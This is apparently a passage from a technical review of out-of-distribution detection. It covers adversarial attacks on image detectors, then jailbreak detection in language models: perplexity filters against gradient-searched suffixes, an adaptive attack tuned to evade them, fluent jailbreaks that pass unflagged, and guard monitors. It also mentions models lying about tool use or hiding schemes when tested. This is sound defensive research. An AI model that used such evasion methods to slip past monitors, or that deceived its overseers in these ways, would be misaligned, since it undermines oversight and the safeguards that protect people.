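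The altered photograph still shows a chimpanzee, so it is still out-of-distribution. Only its score has changed. This makes such images a direct test of the detection claim. Nobody disputes that the input comes from outside the training distribution, and the detector can still miss it. (Outside here means that the image belongs to a new class. As the house numbers showed, such an image can still have a high density in pixel space.)

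### Changes of one brightness step

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, consider two mistakes a detector can make. If it accepts an altered picture of a mailbox, the classifier behind it may call the mailbox a stop sign. If it rejects an altered picture of a real stop sign, a car may fail to stop.

They tested detectors on both mistakes at once by altering normal images to look unfamiliar and OOD images to look familiar. They changed each pixel value by at most 1/255, which is one brightness step. The table gives the average AUROC over six OOD sets for networks trained on CIFAR-10. ODIN is a softmax score computed with a high temperature and a small adjustment to each image.

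| AUROC (%) | Unaltered images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 91.6 | 10.3 |
| ODIN | 93.9 | 28.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 88.5 | 32.5 |
| Outlier exposure | 98.5 | 25.1 |
| Adversarial training | 87.2 | 66.7 |
| Adversarial training and outlier exposure | 97.8 | 78.4 |
| ALOE | 98.3 | 91.3 |
| ALOE with ODIN | 98.6 | 92.7 |

Outlier exposure was the best of the standard methods on unaltered images, but the attack raised its FPR95 from 4.5% to 99.99%. The low confidence that a model learns from this method evidently did not extend to images altered by one brightness step.

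ALOE, the training method that Chen and colleagues propose, extends the lesson to the surrounding images. At each training step it searches for the worst small change to every normal image and every outlier, then adjusts the network to minimise

mean of max over δ of −log p(y | x + δ) + λ · mean of max over δ of H(z + δ)

Here x is a normal image with label y, z is an outlier, and H is the cross-entropy between equal class probabilities and the network's probabilities. H is smallest when the network assigns every class the same probability. The first term is ordinary adversarial training, and the second is outlier exposure with altered outliers. The weight λ was 0.5.

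The network in the row for adversarial training and outlier exposure also trained on altered normal images, but its outliers were unaltered. Its AUROC under attack was 13 percentage points lower than ALOE's. This supports a version of the cause claim, because the detector failed less often when training also constrained the network around the outliers.

The gains were smaller on a harder task, with CIFAR-100 as the normal data. ALOE raised the AUROC under attack from 2.9% for outlier exposure to 61.2%, but its AUROC on unaltered images was 4 points lower. On traffic signs, outlier exposure alone already reached 96.1% under attack.

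These figures depend on the attack being strong enough to find the worst changes. When a network is trained to be unsure around outliers, its output can become so flat there that its gradients are exactly zero, and a gradient-based test may then miss changes that would fool it. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, retested ATOM, a related method by Chen and colleagues. ATOM's published results were near-perfect against changes of up to 8/255. Under a stronger attack limited to 0.01, less than a third of that, the CIFAR-10 model's AUROC was between 8.6% and 40.0% on four OOD sets. They did not retest ALOE, so its figures may or may not hold up.

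### Bounding the confidence around an image

A certified method avoids this problem by calculating a limit that no attack within a given size can exceed. Bitterwolf and colleagues do this with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in the network with a range. A network with two pixels and two classes is enough to show the steps:

1. Suppose the pixels are a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.01. Then a lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and b between 0.39 and 0.41.
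2. Calculate the range of each hidden unit. The unit max(0, 3a − 2b) is largest when a is as high and b as low as possible, so it lies between 0.65 and 0.75. The unit max(0, 2b − a) lies between 0.27 and 0.33.
3. Combine the ranges. If the first class's logit exceeds the second's by the sum of the two units, the gap is at most 0.75 + 0.33 = 1.08.
4. Convert the gap to a probability. The confidence is at most 1/(1 + e^−1.08), or 74.7%. For the original image the gap is 1.00 and the confidence 73.1%.

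The limit is valid but slightly too high, because the first unit reaches its maximum at b = 0.39 and the second at b = 0.41, and b cannot have both values at once. The largest gap an attacker can produce is 1.02. In a deep network this excess builds up from layer to layer, so the limits are usually useless unless training keeps them small.

GOOD, the method of Bitterwolf and colleagues, trains the network to classify normal images as usual while penalising high upper limits on the logit gaps around outliers. For the chimpanzee photograph, one GOOD network's confidence is guaranteed not to exceed 22.7% under any change of up to 0.01 per pixel value. Complete uncertainty among ten classes would give a confidence of 10%.

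In these tests, only the OOD images are altered. The guaranteed AUROC is the probability that a random normal image has a higher confidence than the upper limit on the confidence of a random OOD image. The true worst-case AUROC lies between this value and the AUROC under any actual attack.

With house numbers as the normal data, the guaranteed AUROC was between 97.3% and 99.8% on four OOD sets, for changes of up to 0.03. The network was 96.3% accurate, slightly better than an ordinary network. With handwritten digits as the normal data and letters as the OOD set, the AUROC was 99.0% on unaltered images, but the guaranteed AUROC was only 3.3% for changes of up to 0.3. Attacks reduced the AUROC to 53.8%, so the true worst case could be anywhere between 3.3% and 53.8%.

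CIFAR-10 was harder because the outliers, taken from 80 Million Tiny Images, included pictures of CIFAR-10 classes. A network required to have low confidence on every outlier also becomes less confident on CIFAR-10 images. When GOOD bounded the confidence around all outliers, the guaranteed AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 54.2%, but the AUROC on unaltered images fell to 70.0%, compared with 92.4% for outlier exposure. Bounding the confidence around only the easiest 80% of outliers in each batch gave a guaranteed AUROC of 42.3% and an AUROC of 85.6% on unaltered images.

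This second network still classified 90.1% of normal CIFAR-10 images correctly, about as many as an ordinary network of the same design. Classifiers certified by interval arithmetic to resist attacks on normal images had reached only 71.2%, even though the certification covered slightly smaller changes. Tramèr's argument that detection is nearly as hard as robust classification does not apply here, because it concerns points around normal images. GOOD's guarantee does not cover those points, and the network can have low confidence everywhere around an outlier.

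### Adding a certified detector to an ordinary classifier

Interval limits grow too loose in large networks, so GOOD needs a fairly shallow classifier. Meinke and colleagues got around this with ProoD, which certifies only a small separate network. This network estimates the probability q(x) that an image is in-distribution. ProoD then combines it with an ordinary classifier's probability for each class:

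p(y|x) = q(x) · p_classifier(y|x) + (1 − q(x))/K

where K is the number of classes. If q is close to 0, every class gets a probability of about 1/K, whatever the classifier's output. The classifier's probability can never exceed 1, so the confidence is at most q + (1 − q)/K. If interval arithmetic shows that q stays below 0.3 around an OOD image and there are ten classes, the confidence cannot exceed 0.3 + 0.07 = 37%.

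The classifier, trained with outlier exposure, handles unaltered OOD images well. The certified network is a much weaker detector, but it limits the damage when an attack makes the classifier overconfident. The table compares CIFAR-10 models for changes of up to 0.01, using versions that Meinke and colleagues trained on the same outliers. The guarantee is zero by convention for methods that provide no limit.

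| (%) | Classification accuracy | AUROC, SVHN | Under attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0 | 93.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9 | 97.3 | 0.0 | 0 |
| GOOD, 80% of outliers | 87.4 | 90.8 | 76.8 | 43.4 |
| ProoD | 95.0 | 98.3 | 54.1 | 53.3 |

ProoD loses no accuracy, and its guarantee is within a percentage point of what the attacks achieved. The guaranteed AUROC ranged from 38.2% to 58.3% on the other three OOD sets. It ranged from 9.0% to 22.5% with CIFAR-100 as the normal data, and from 52.7% to 67.4% with nine kinds of animal from ImageNet.

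These figures are low, since a detector that flagged images at random would have an AUROC of 50% that no attack could reduce. ProoD is more useful than such a detector because it works well on unaltered images, but it protects only weakly against altered ones. At the usual 95% threshold, the attacks got at least 98.7% of altered OOD images past the CIFAR-10 model.

Part of the reason is that ProoD needs an adjustment to work well on unaltered images. Training the certified network with equal weight on normal and OOD images makes q too low for normal use, so Meinke and colleagues raise it after training. For CIFAR-10, they multiply the odds that an image is in-distribution by e³, or about 20. In the example above, this raises the limit on q from 0.3 to 0.90 and the limit on confidence from 37% to 91%. Many normal images have confidence below 91%, so a threshold that accepts nearly all normal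 images cannot exclude the altered image.

### What a guarantee covers

A certificate of this kind applies only to one image and the small region around it. The limit of 22.7% holds for one chimpanzee photograph, and the limit for another photograph might be 99%. When the network is confident about an unknown image, the user cannot tell whether the image is normal or is an unfamiliar one that has no useful limit. The guaranteed AUROC summarises the limits for a particular test set. Useful limits on OOD sets that were not used in training are encouraging, but they don't prove anything about other kinds of unfamiliar input.

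The certificates also cover only changes that alter each pixel value by no more than a fixed amount. A rotation or a sticker on the object would usually exceed that limit. Both methods also need a suitable collection of outliers for training.

ProoD also guarantees that confidence falls towards 1/K as an input moves away from the origin along a straight line, under a mild condition that held in every case Meinke and colleagues checked. The guarantee holds because the certified network has only negative weights in its output layer, which drives q towards 0. It prevents the growing confidence of ReLU networks far from the data, but does not cover unfamiliar images at ordinary pixel values.

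### Averaging over random noise

Randomised smoothing can certify a classifier of any size. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and averages the classifier's probabilities. The average changes slowly as the image changes, because the noisy copies of two similar images largely overlap. If the noise has standard deviation σ, a change of Euclidean length r can raise the average by at most about 0.8r/σ.

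*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) uses this to set an upper limit on the confidence around an image. If the highest average probability p is above one half, the certificate covers changes of length up to σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.12, as in the paper's tests, and p = 0.6, it covers changes of length up to 0.03 and limits the confidence to 80%. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255 is a change of length 0.22, well outside that range. At p = 0.67, the limit at the edge of the certified region exceeds 100%, so it does not restrict the confidence there.

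The guaranteed AUROCs are hard to interpret because Franco and colleagues gave a score of 0 to every image with p of one half or less, even though the certificate doesn't cover those images. By this measure, ATOM had a guaranteed AUROC of 97.2% on CIFAR-10, but actual attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 0.01, much more than the certified changes, reduced its AUROC to 44.7%. The certificate also requires 10,000 noisy copies of each image and holds only with high probability.

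Franco and colleagues' full detector, DISTRO, places a single diffusion denoising step in front of ProoD's classifier and keeps the certified network. Under attack, its average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 83.2%, against 64.2% for ProoD, and it matched ProoD on unaltered images. When they retrained both methods with the same architecture and outliers, the gap shrank to 71.7% against 64.6% on CIFAR-10 and 51.9% against 49.2% on CIFAR-100. Diffusion purifiers have looked stronger in early tests than in later ones, and Franco and colleagues acknowledge that the denoiser's randomness makes standard attacks less effective.

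A more recent detector, ROSS, uses noise without offering a certificate. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, compute an existing score on 25 noisy copies of an image, then take the median and measure how much the scores vary. If the median indicates that the image is familiar enough, ROSS treats the image as even more familiar when the scores vary little.

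With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and OOD images altered by up to 8/255, the energy score had an AUROC of 3.2%, and the best version of ROSS had 58.8%. That version still accepted 82% of the altered images as normal at the usual threshold. Its AUROC was 81.0% when the changes were limited to 2/255.

Adding more noise worsens detection on unaltered images but, up to a point, improves it under attack. In a version of ROSS built on another score, noise with a standard deviation of 0.025 gave an AUROC of 91.2% on unaltered images and 18.9% under the 8/255 attack. Raising the noise to 0.1 changed these to 84.7% and 54.3%. At 0.25 they were 58.8% and 50.5%, so the detector was hardly better than guessing on either.

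Stoica and colleagues reason that scores should be unstable for unfamiliar images because these lie in uncharted regions where the network behaves erratically. Their results support this only on CIFAR-10, where the spread of the scores alone had an AUROC of 70.5%. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where the AUROC was 34.4% and 38.4%, scores usually varied less for unfamiliar images than for normal ones, so a network can evidently be stable in regions where training did not constrain it.

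The main attacks targeted the underlying score and did not account for the smoothing. An adaptive attack, aimed at ROSS itself, did slightly worse, leaving the AUROC about 3 points higher. But an attacker who knows the detector can always use the simpler attack, so this result suggests that the adaptive attack was poorly optimised and is little evidence that ROSS is secure.

### Two opposite meanings of robust

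Papers on "robust" detectors disagree about what a detector should do with an attacked normal image. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, compared 16 detectors that work with an already trained classifier. They attacked the classifier on normal images and counted a detector as successful when it flagged the attacked image. The table shows some of their AUROCs for an ImageNet ResNet-50, with PGD and FGSM perturbations capped at 4/255.

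| AUROC (%) | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.1 | 74.4 | 63.8 |
| SCALE | 0.2 | 66.3 | 57.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 55.7 | 68.4 | 58.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.95 | 52.9 | 49.2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 95.2 | 73.3 | 65.1 |

The Mahalanobis distance detected PGD almost perfectly but was close to chance on the other two attacks. None of these attacks was designed to evade a detector. When Chen and colleagues aimed their attack at the Mahalanobis distance itself, changes of 1/255 were enough to bring its AUROC on CIFAR-10 well below chance.

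Chen and colleagues would instead count it as an error when these detectors flag an altered stop sign, because in their view a small change that preserves an image's meaning also keeps it in the distribution. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which combines adversarial training with a smoother loss, also objects to treating attacked images as OOD. Meinke and colleagues take a middle position. They consider an image with something like camera noise still normal, but think other small changes may be so atypical that the result should arguably count as OOD.

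To support their view, Chen and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers with changes of up to 1/255 and ran nine detectors on the altered images. The detectors flagged between 0.06% and 13% of them, compared with the 5% that would be normal for clean images. Chen and colleagues concluded that such images are closer to in-distribution than to OOD. But their experiments also show that a tiny change can make an OOD image score as in-distribution, so the score cannot establish where an altered image belongs.

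## Flagging jailbreak prompts in language models

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. Some jailbreaks contain gibberish that an optimisation program found to work. Others are fluent and hide the request in a role-play or a hypothetical story. If the unexplored-subspace view applies to text, jailbreaks should be rare compared with ordinary prompts, and a rarity score should detect them.

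Unlike an adversarial image, which has to stay close to a normal one, a jailbreak does not have to resemble a harmless prompt. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, point out that people don't check prompts before a model answers them, so attackers gain little by making a change hard to notice. The main limit on a prompt is how much text the model accepts. Attackers can therefore use very strange text, which should be easy to detect, but they can also write text that reads like an ordinary request.

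### Two kinds of training data

A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 has one training set, so the meaning of "in-distribution" is clear. A language model learns to predict much of the internet's text in pretraining, then learns how to follow instructions and what to refuse from a much smaller set of examples in post-training. The pretraining text includes stories, role-play, computer code and many languages, so few readable prompts are entirely unlike it. But a prompt that resembles the pretraining text can still be unlike anything in the post-training examples.

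Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, use post-training data as the reference distribution because they believe models learn most of their safety behaviour from it. This makes it hard to build a test with existing models, which have already learned from vast safety datasets. Researchers would have to find kinds of misbehaviour that no developer had covered. Developers would then probably train their next models on these, and the test would soon be out of date.

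Feng and colleagues avoided this by training their own monitors on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. They left out jailbreaks and six other kinds of failure, which they used as test sets. To check for leaks, they had a language model search samples of the training data for each kind of failure. It usually flagged fewer than 1% of conversations, and most of those flags were wrong.

### How perplexity measures surprise

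The simplest rarity score for text is perplexity. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text x with n tokens, the perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σ_t log p(x_t | earlier tokens))

Suppose the four tokens of an ordinary phrase have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1. Their product is 0.0025, or 1/400, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 400, about 4.5. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.5 equally likely tokens. If four tokens of gibberish have probabilities of 0.002, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.0005, the perplexity is 1,000. Perplexity is closely related to the bits per dimension used for images, and a value of 1,000 corresponds to about 10 bits per token.

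Averaging over a whole prompt can hide a short attack. If 80 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 20 and the 20 tokens after them have a perplexity of 5,000, the whole prompt's perplexity is only about 60. A windowed filter instead computes the perplexity of each short stretch of text and flags the prompt if any stretch exceeds the threshold.

### Filters for gibberish suffixes

In 2023, Jain and colleagues tested both kinds of filter on greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that searches for a string of tokens to append to a harmful request. They used 20-token strings and five open models, most with about 7 billion parameters. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity found in AdvBench, a collection of plain harmful requests, so all of those requests passed. The filters were therefore set to detect the strangeness of the suffix, not the harm in the request.

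Without a filter, the attack succeeded 79% of the time on one model and 96% on another. The whole-prompt filter let through 1% of the attacked prompts on one of the five models and none on the others. The windowed filter, which checked stretches of ten tokens, caught them all. But on average the whole-prompt filter also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter flagged 9%, which Jain and colleagues considered too many to reject outright. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that code, web addresses and mathematics can also have high perplexity, so a single threshold may not suit every topic.

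Jain and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that minimises

(1 − α) · L_target + α · L_perplexity

where L_target is low when the jailbreak works and L_perplexity is low when the text is predictable. With α set to 0.1, the attack almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but it then worked about as often as a harmful request with no suffix at all. Shortening the suffix to ten tokens helped. These suffixes succeeded 52% of the time on average, and 32% passed the windowed filter.

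This result is better than most image detectors have achieved against adaptive attacks. An attacker can adjust a pixel by a tiny amount but must replace whole tokens to change a prompt, which makes it harder to jailbreak the model and evade the detector at the same time. Jain and colleagues cautioned that better optimisers might make this easier.

### Fluent jailbreaks

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, cite a 2023 study by Alon and Kamfonas in which nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000. An attacker can avoid such high perplexity by writing readable text, and Alon and Kamfonas noted that their filter failed on jailbreaks written by people.

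Pratap and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on 100 fluent jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources, using five thresholds and six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters. The filter flagged none of the 3,000 resulting records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. All the records come from the same 100 prompts, so the effective sample is smaller than 3,000. But the jailbreaks' perplexity was at or below the range for harmless prompts, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also reject most harmless traffic.

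### Distance from harmless prompts

Other detectors use the model's internal activations. At each layer, a language model computes a vector for every token. In most such models, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole prompt. A detector can fit a Gaussian to the last-token vectors of harmless prompts, then flag a new prompt if its last-token vector is a large Mahalanobis distance from that Gaussian.

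This can appear to work almost perfectly. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested the distance on LLaVA, which accepts both images and text. With the Gaussian fitted to 414 harmless prompts, the detector had an AUROC of 99.4% on three collections of jailbreaks. However, the harmless test prompts came from the same collection as the ones used for fitting, so a detector could do well just by recognising that collection.

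JailDAM, an earlier detector, also learns only from harmless inputs and flags inputs that it reconstructs poorly. In a further experiment, its AUROC fell from 91.3% in the original kind of test to 70.6% when the test included harmless inputs from new sources, such as questions about medical images. It still caught 95% of the jailbreaks, but it also flagged many harmless inputs because they were unfamiliar, so the share of its flags that were correct fell from 95% to 57%.

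The same paper proposes Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS), which compares an input with both harmless and malicious examples:

s(x) = distance to the nearest harmless group − distance to the nearest malicious group

A high RCS score means that the input is closer to the malicious examples than to the harmless ones. Suppose a medical question and a jailbreak are both 30 units from the nearest harmless group, but 45 and 12 units from the nearest malicious one. A detector that uses only harmless prompts gives both a score of 30, while RCS gives the question −15 and the jailbreak 18. The RCS score approximates the log of the ratio of the malicious density to the harmless density. Li and colleagues similarly argued, for images, that a density model estimates only one of the two densities in the ratio that a detector needs.

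RCS has three steps:

1. Choose a layer by comparing pairs of harmless and malicious prompts with nearly identical wording. The middle layers separated these pairs best.
2. Train a small network to reduce the last token's vector from thousands of numbers to 256. The training objective keeps prompts from the same dataset together and moves the harmless and malicious groups apart.
3. Compute the score. One version fits a Gaussian to each dataset and uses Mahalanobis distances. The other uses the distances to the 50th-nearest harmless example and the 50th-nearest malicious one.

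The table gives average results for LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, each with about 7 billion parameters. The test included a type of attack absent from the training data.

| (%) | AUROC | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | 78.9 | 70.6 | 27.1 |
| JailDAM with a malicious comparison group | 91.5 | 93.4 | 24.4 |
| RCS with Gaussians, LLaVA | 98.6 | 97.2 | 15.2 |
| RCS with neighbours, LLaVA | 97.7 | 94.1 | 10.1 |
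| RCS with Gaussians, Qwen | 98.1 | 98.2 | 24.2 |
| RCS with neighbours, Qwen | 96.1 | 96.3 | 18.7 |

Adding malicious examples to JailDAM without changing its features raised its AUROC by 12.6 percentage points. The added examples therefore account for much of the improvement over the original JailDAM.

The false alarm rates are high for detectors with such good AUROCs, probably because the thresholds came from the training data and did not suit the test inputs. If 10 of 10,000 inputs were jailbreaks, even the lowest rate in the table would produce about 1,000 false alarms and 9 or 10 correct ones. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but someone would have to choose it without knowing which harmless inputs the detector will receive.

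RCS also depends on which attacks its training data includes. Both versions failed to detect jailbreaks that spread a harmful request over several conversation turns when the training data contained no examples of them. Adding 5 to 10 examples improved detection dramatically. Outlier exposure for images has the same limitation.

### Small changes to normal processing

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) recorded the activations of eight language models on harmless prompts and hand-written jailbreaks. They used a method called tensor decomposition to summarise each prompt's activations at each layer in 20 numbers. A simple classifier could reliably distinguish the two groups from these numbers, even in early layers. This pattern is subtler than the abnormal activations throughout the network that might appear if jailbreaks pushed a model far outside its normal range.

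Yet the average size of the activations was broadly similar for both groups, especially in the Llama and Mistral models. The differences were small, consistent and limited to particular layers and positions in the text. Attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, also changed only in some places. Kadali and Papalexakis conclude that jailbreaks add structured changes to otherwise normal processing and do not disrupt the model as a whole.

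This counts against a crude version of the claim that adversarial inputs lie in unexplored regions, in which a jailbreak produces wildly abnormal activity. It doesn't rule out a more precise version, because average sizes would not reveal every unusual activation. Two vectors can have the same length but point in different directions, and a small movement can be very unusual if activations rarely vary in that direction.

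The classifier may also have learned to recognise the style of jailbreaks more than whatever makes them work. Three of the eight models had only been pretrained, with no training to refuse requests, and a fourth had its safety training removed. The two kinds of prompt were distinguishable in these models too, although there was little or no refusal for a jailbreak to overcome. Kadali and Papalexakis warn that a layer where the prompts are easy to distinguish does not necessarily cause the jailbreak.

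They also tried skipping the layers where the classifier detected the strongest signs of a jailbreak. In the model without safety training, this blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left the answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts intact. But they counted a garbled or repetitive answer as a blocked jailbreak, and skipping layers can garble an answer even if those layers play no part in jailbreaks. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the signal is useful for defence than that those layers cause jailbreaks.

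### Combining novelty with a safety classifier

Feng and colleagues tested novelty detection as a supplement to a guard model, a classifier that judges whether a conversation is safe. Their benchmark is called Misalignment Out Of Distribution (MOOD). Apart from jailbreaks, it covers failures such as extreme flattery, insecure code and lying about the use of software tools. They combine the scores as

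S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_novelty(x)

and choose the largest λ that does not reduce detection of the kinds of unsafe conversation that the guard already knows. They then set the threshold so that the monitor flags 1% of familiar, safe conversations.

They translated safe conversations into Swahili to measure false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless text. The table shows results for monitors based on Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters. The average covers all seven kinds of failure.

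| Flagged (%) | Jailbreaks | Average failure | Harmless Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 46.3 | 38.8 | 0.0 |
| Guard and perplexity | 61.1 | 43.1 | 10.9 |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance | 64.7 | 44.8 | 98.4 |
| Guard and both | 70.0 | 45.7 | 97.8 |

The Mahalanobis distance was the most useful single addition in five of the six models tested. A 1.5-billion-parameter guard combined with both novelty scores caught 36.7% of failures on average, slightly more than the 36.0% caught by a 32-billion-parameter guard alone. Every method caught less than a fifth of the insecure code and less than a fifth of the lies about software tools.

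Perplexity helped in Feng and colleagues' tests, although it failed completely in Pratap and colleagues'. The two studies used different prompts and measured perplexity against different references. Feng and colleagues gave their scoring model extra training on safe conversations, then measured the perplexity of whole conversations, including the answers. After that training, the model can assign high perplexity to a harmful answer even if it is fluent.

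The Swahili column shows a drawback of relying on novelty. The monitor with the Mahalanobis distance flagged harmless Swahili conversations more often than it flagged jailbreaks. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Gaussian reduced the false alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6%, while the average detection rate for failures stayed at 44.8%. The false alarm rate probably fell because even a few examples add variance in the directions that distinguish Swahili, so the distance gives those directions less weight. This might also make the monitor less likely to flag harmful requests in Swahili.

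Developers can repeat this correction whenever a new kind of harmless text causes false alarms. But someone first has to check that the text is harmless, and until then the monitor may reject a whole group of users.

### Location, cause and detection in text

The claim that adversarial inputs lie in unexplored regions holds for gibberish suffixes, which are rare by the standards of ordinary text. It fails for the fluent jailbreaks that Pratap and colleagues tested, at least when perplexity is the measure. In activations, whether the claim holds depends on the kind of failure. Feng and colleagues found that familiar conversations in their largest guard model lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Extreme flattery and attempts to control the user fell along the same line, so a distance score added little for them. Lies about software tools lay farther from it. However, Li and colleagues'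 experiment with cats and dogs showed that familiar activations don't prove that an input is familiar.

The evidence that jailbreaks work because they lie in unexplored regions is stronger if "unexplored" means not covered by safety training. A guard model with 2 billion parameters caught 86.6% of unsafe conversations of the kind it had trained on, but only 27.4% of jailbreaks. Jailbreaks might be harder to recognise in any case, since many disguise the request. But when Feng and colleagues also trained the guard on the other six kinds of failure, it caught 44.1% of jailbreaks, even though it still hadn't trained on any.

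They then asked whether this improvement came from the variety of the training data or from particular failures that resemble jailbreaks. They trained six separate guards, each on the original data plus one additional kind of failure. At least one of these guards caught 46.3% of the jailbreaks, so training on all six kinds together gave no further benefit. The combined training did help with scheming, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and hides a malicious plan, raising detection from 36.1% to 70.2%. Wider training can therefore improve detection of some failures, but not reliably.

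These experiments concern monitors, and the models that jailbreaks attack may fail for other reasons. Pratap and colleagues' results show that the rarity of a prompt's wording alone doesn't explain why a model fails. The perplexity filter flagged nothing, and the same 100 prompts succeeded 52% of the time on one model and never on two others. The difference must come largely from the models, though the study doesn't identify which part of their training was responsible.

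The results on gibberish prompts best support the detection claim, because even an adaptive attacker had to give up much of the attack's strength. For fluent prompts, RCS's high AUROCs depend on examples of malicious prompts, so they aren't evidence that rarity alone is enough to flag a jailbreak. Tramèr's theorem about the difficulty of detection doesn't settle whether jailbreaks can be detected, because it assumes a limit on how far an attacker can move an input, and jailbreaks have no such limit.

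*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested a wider range of novelty scores on models with deliberately added quirks. One score used a sparse autoencoder to count the features that a new input activated but trusted data never had. This is almost a direct test for unexplored directions. None of the detectors worked across all the models and tasks.
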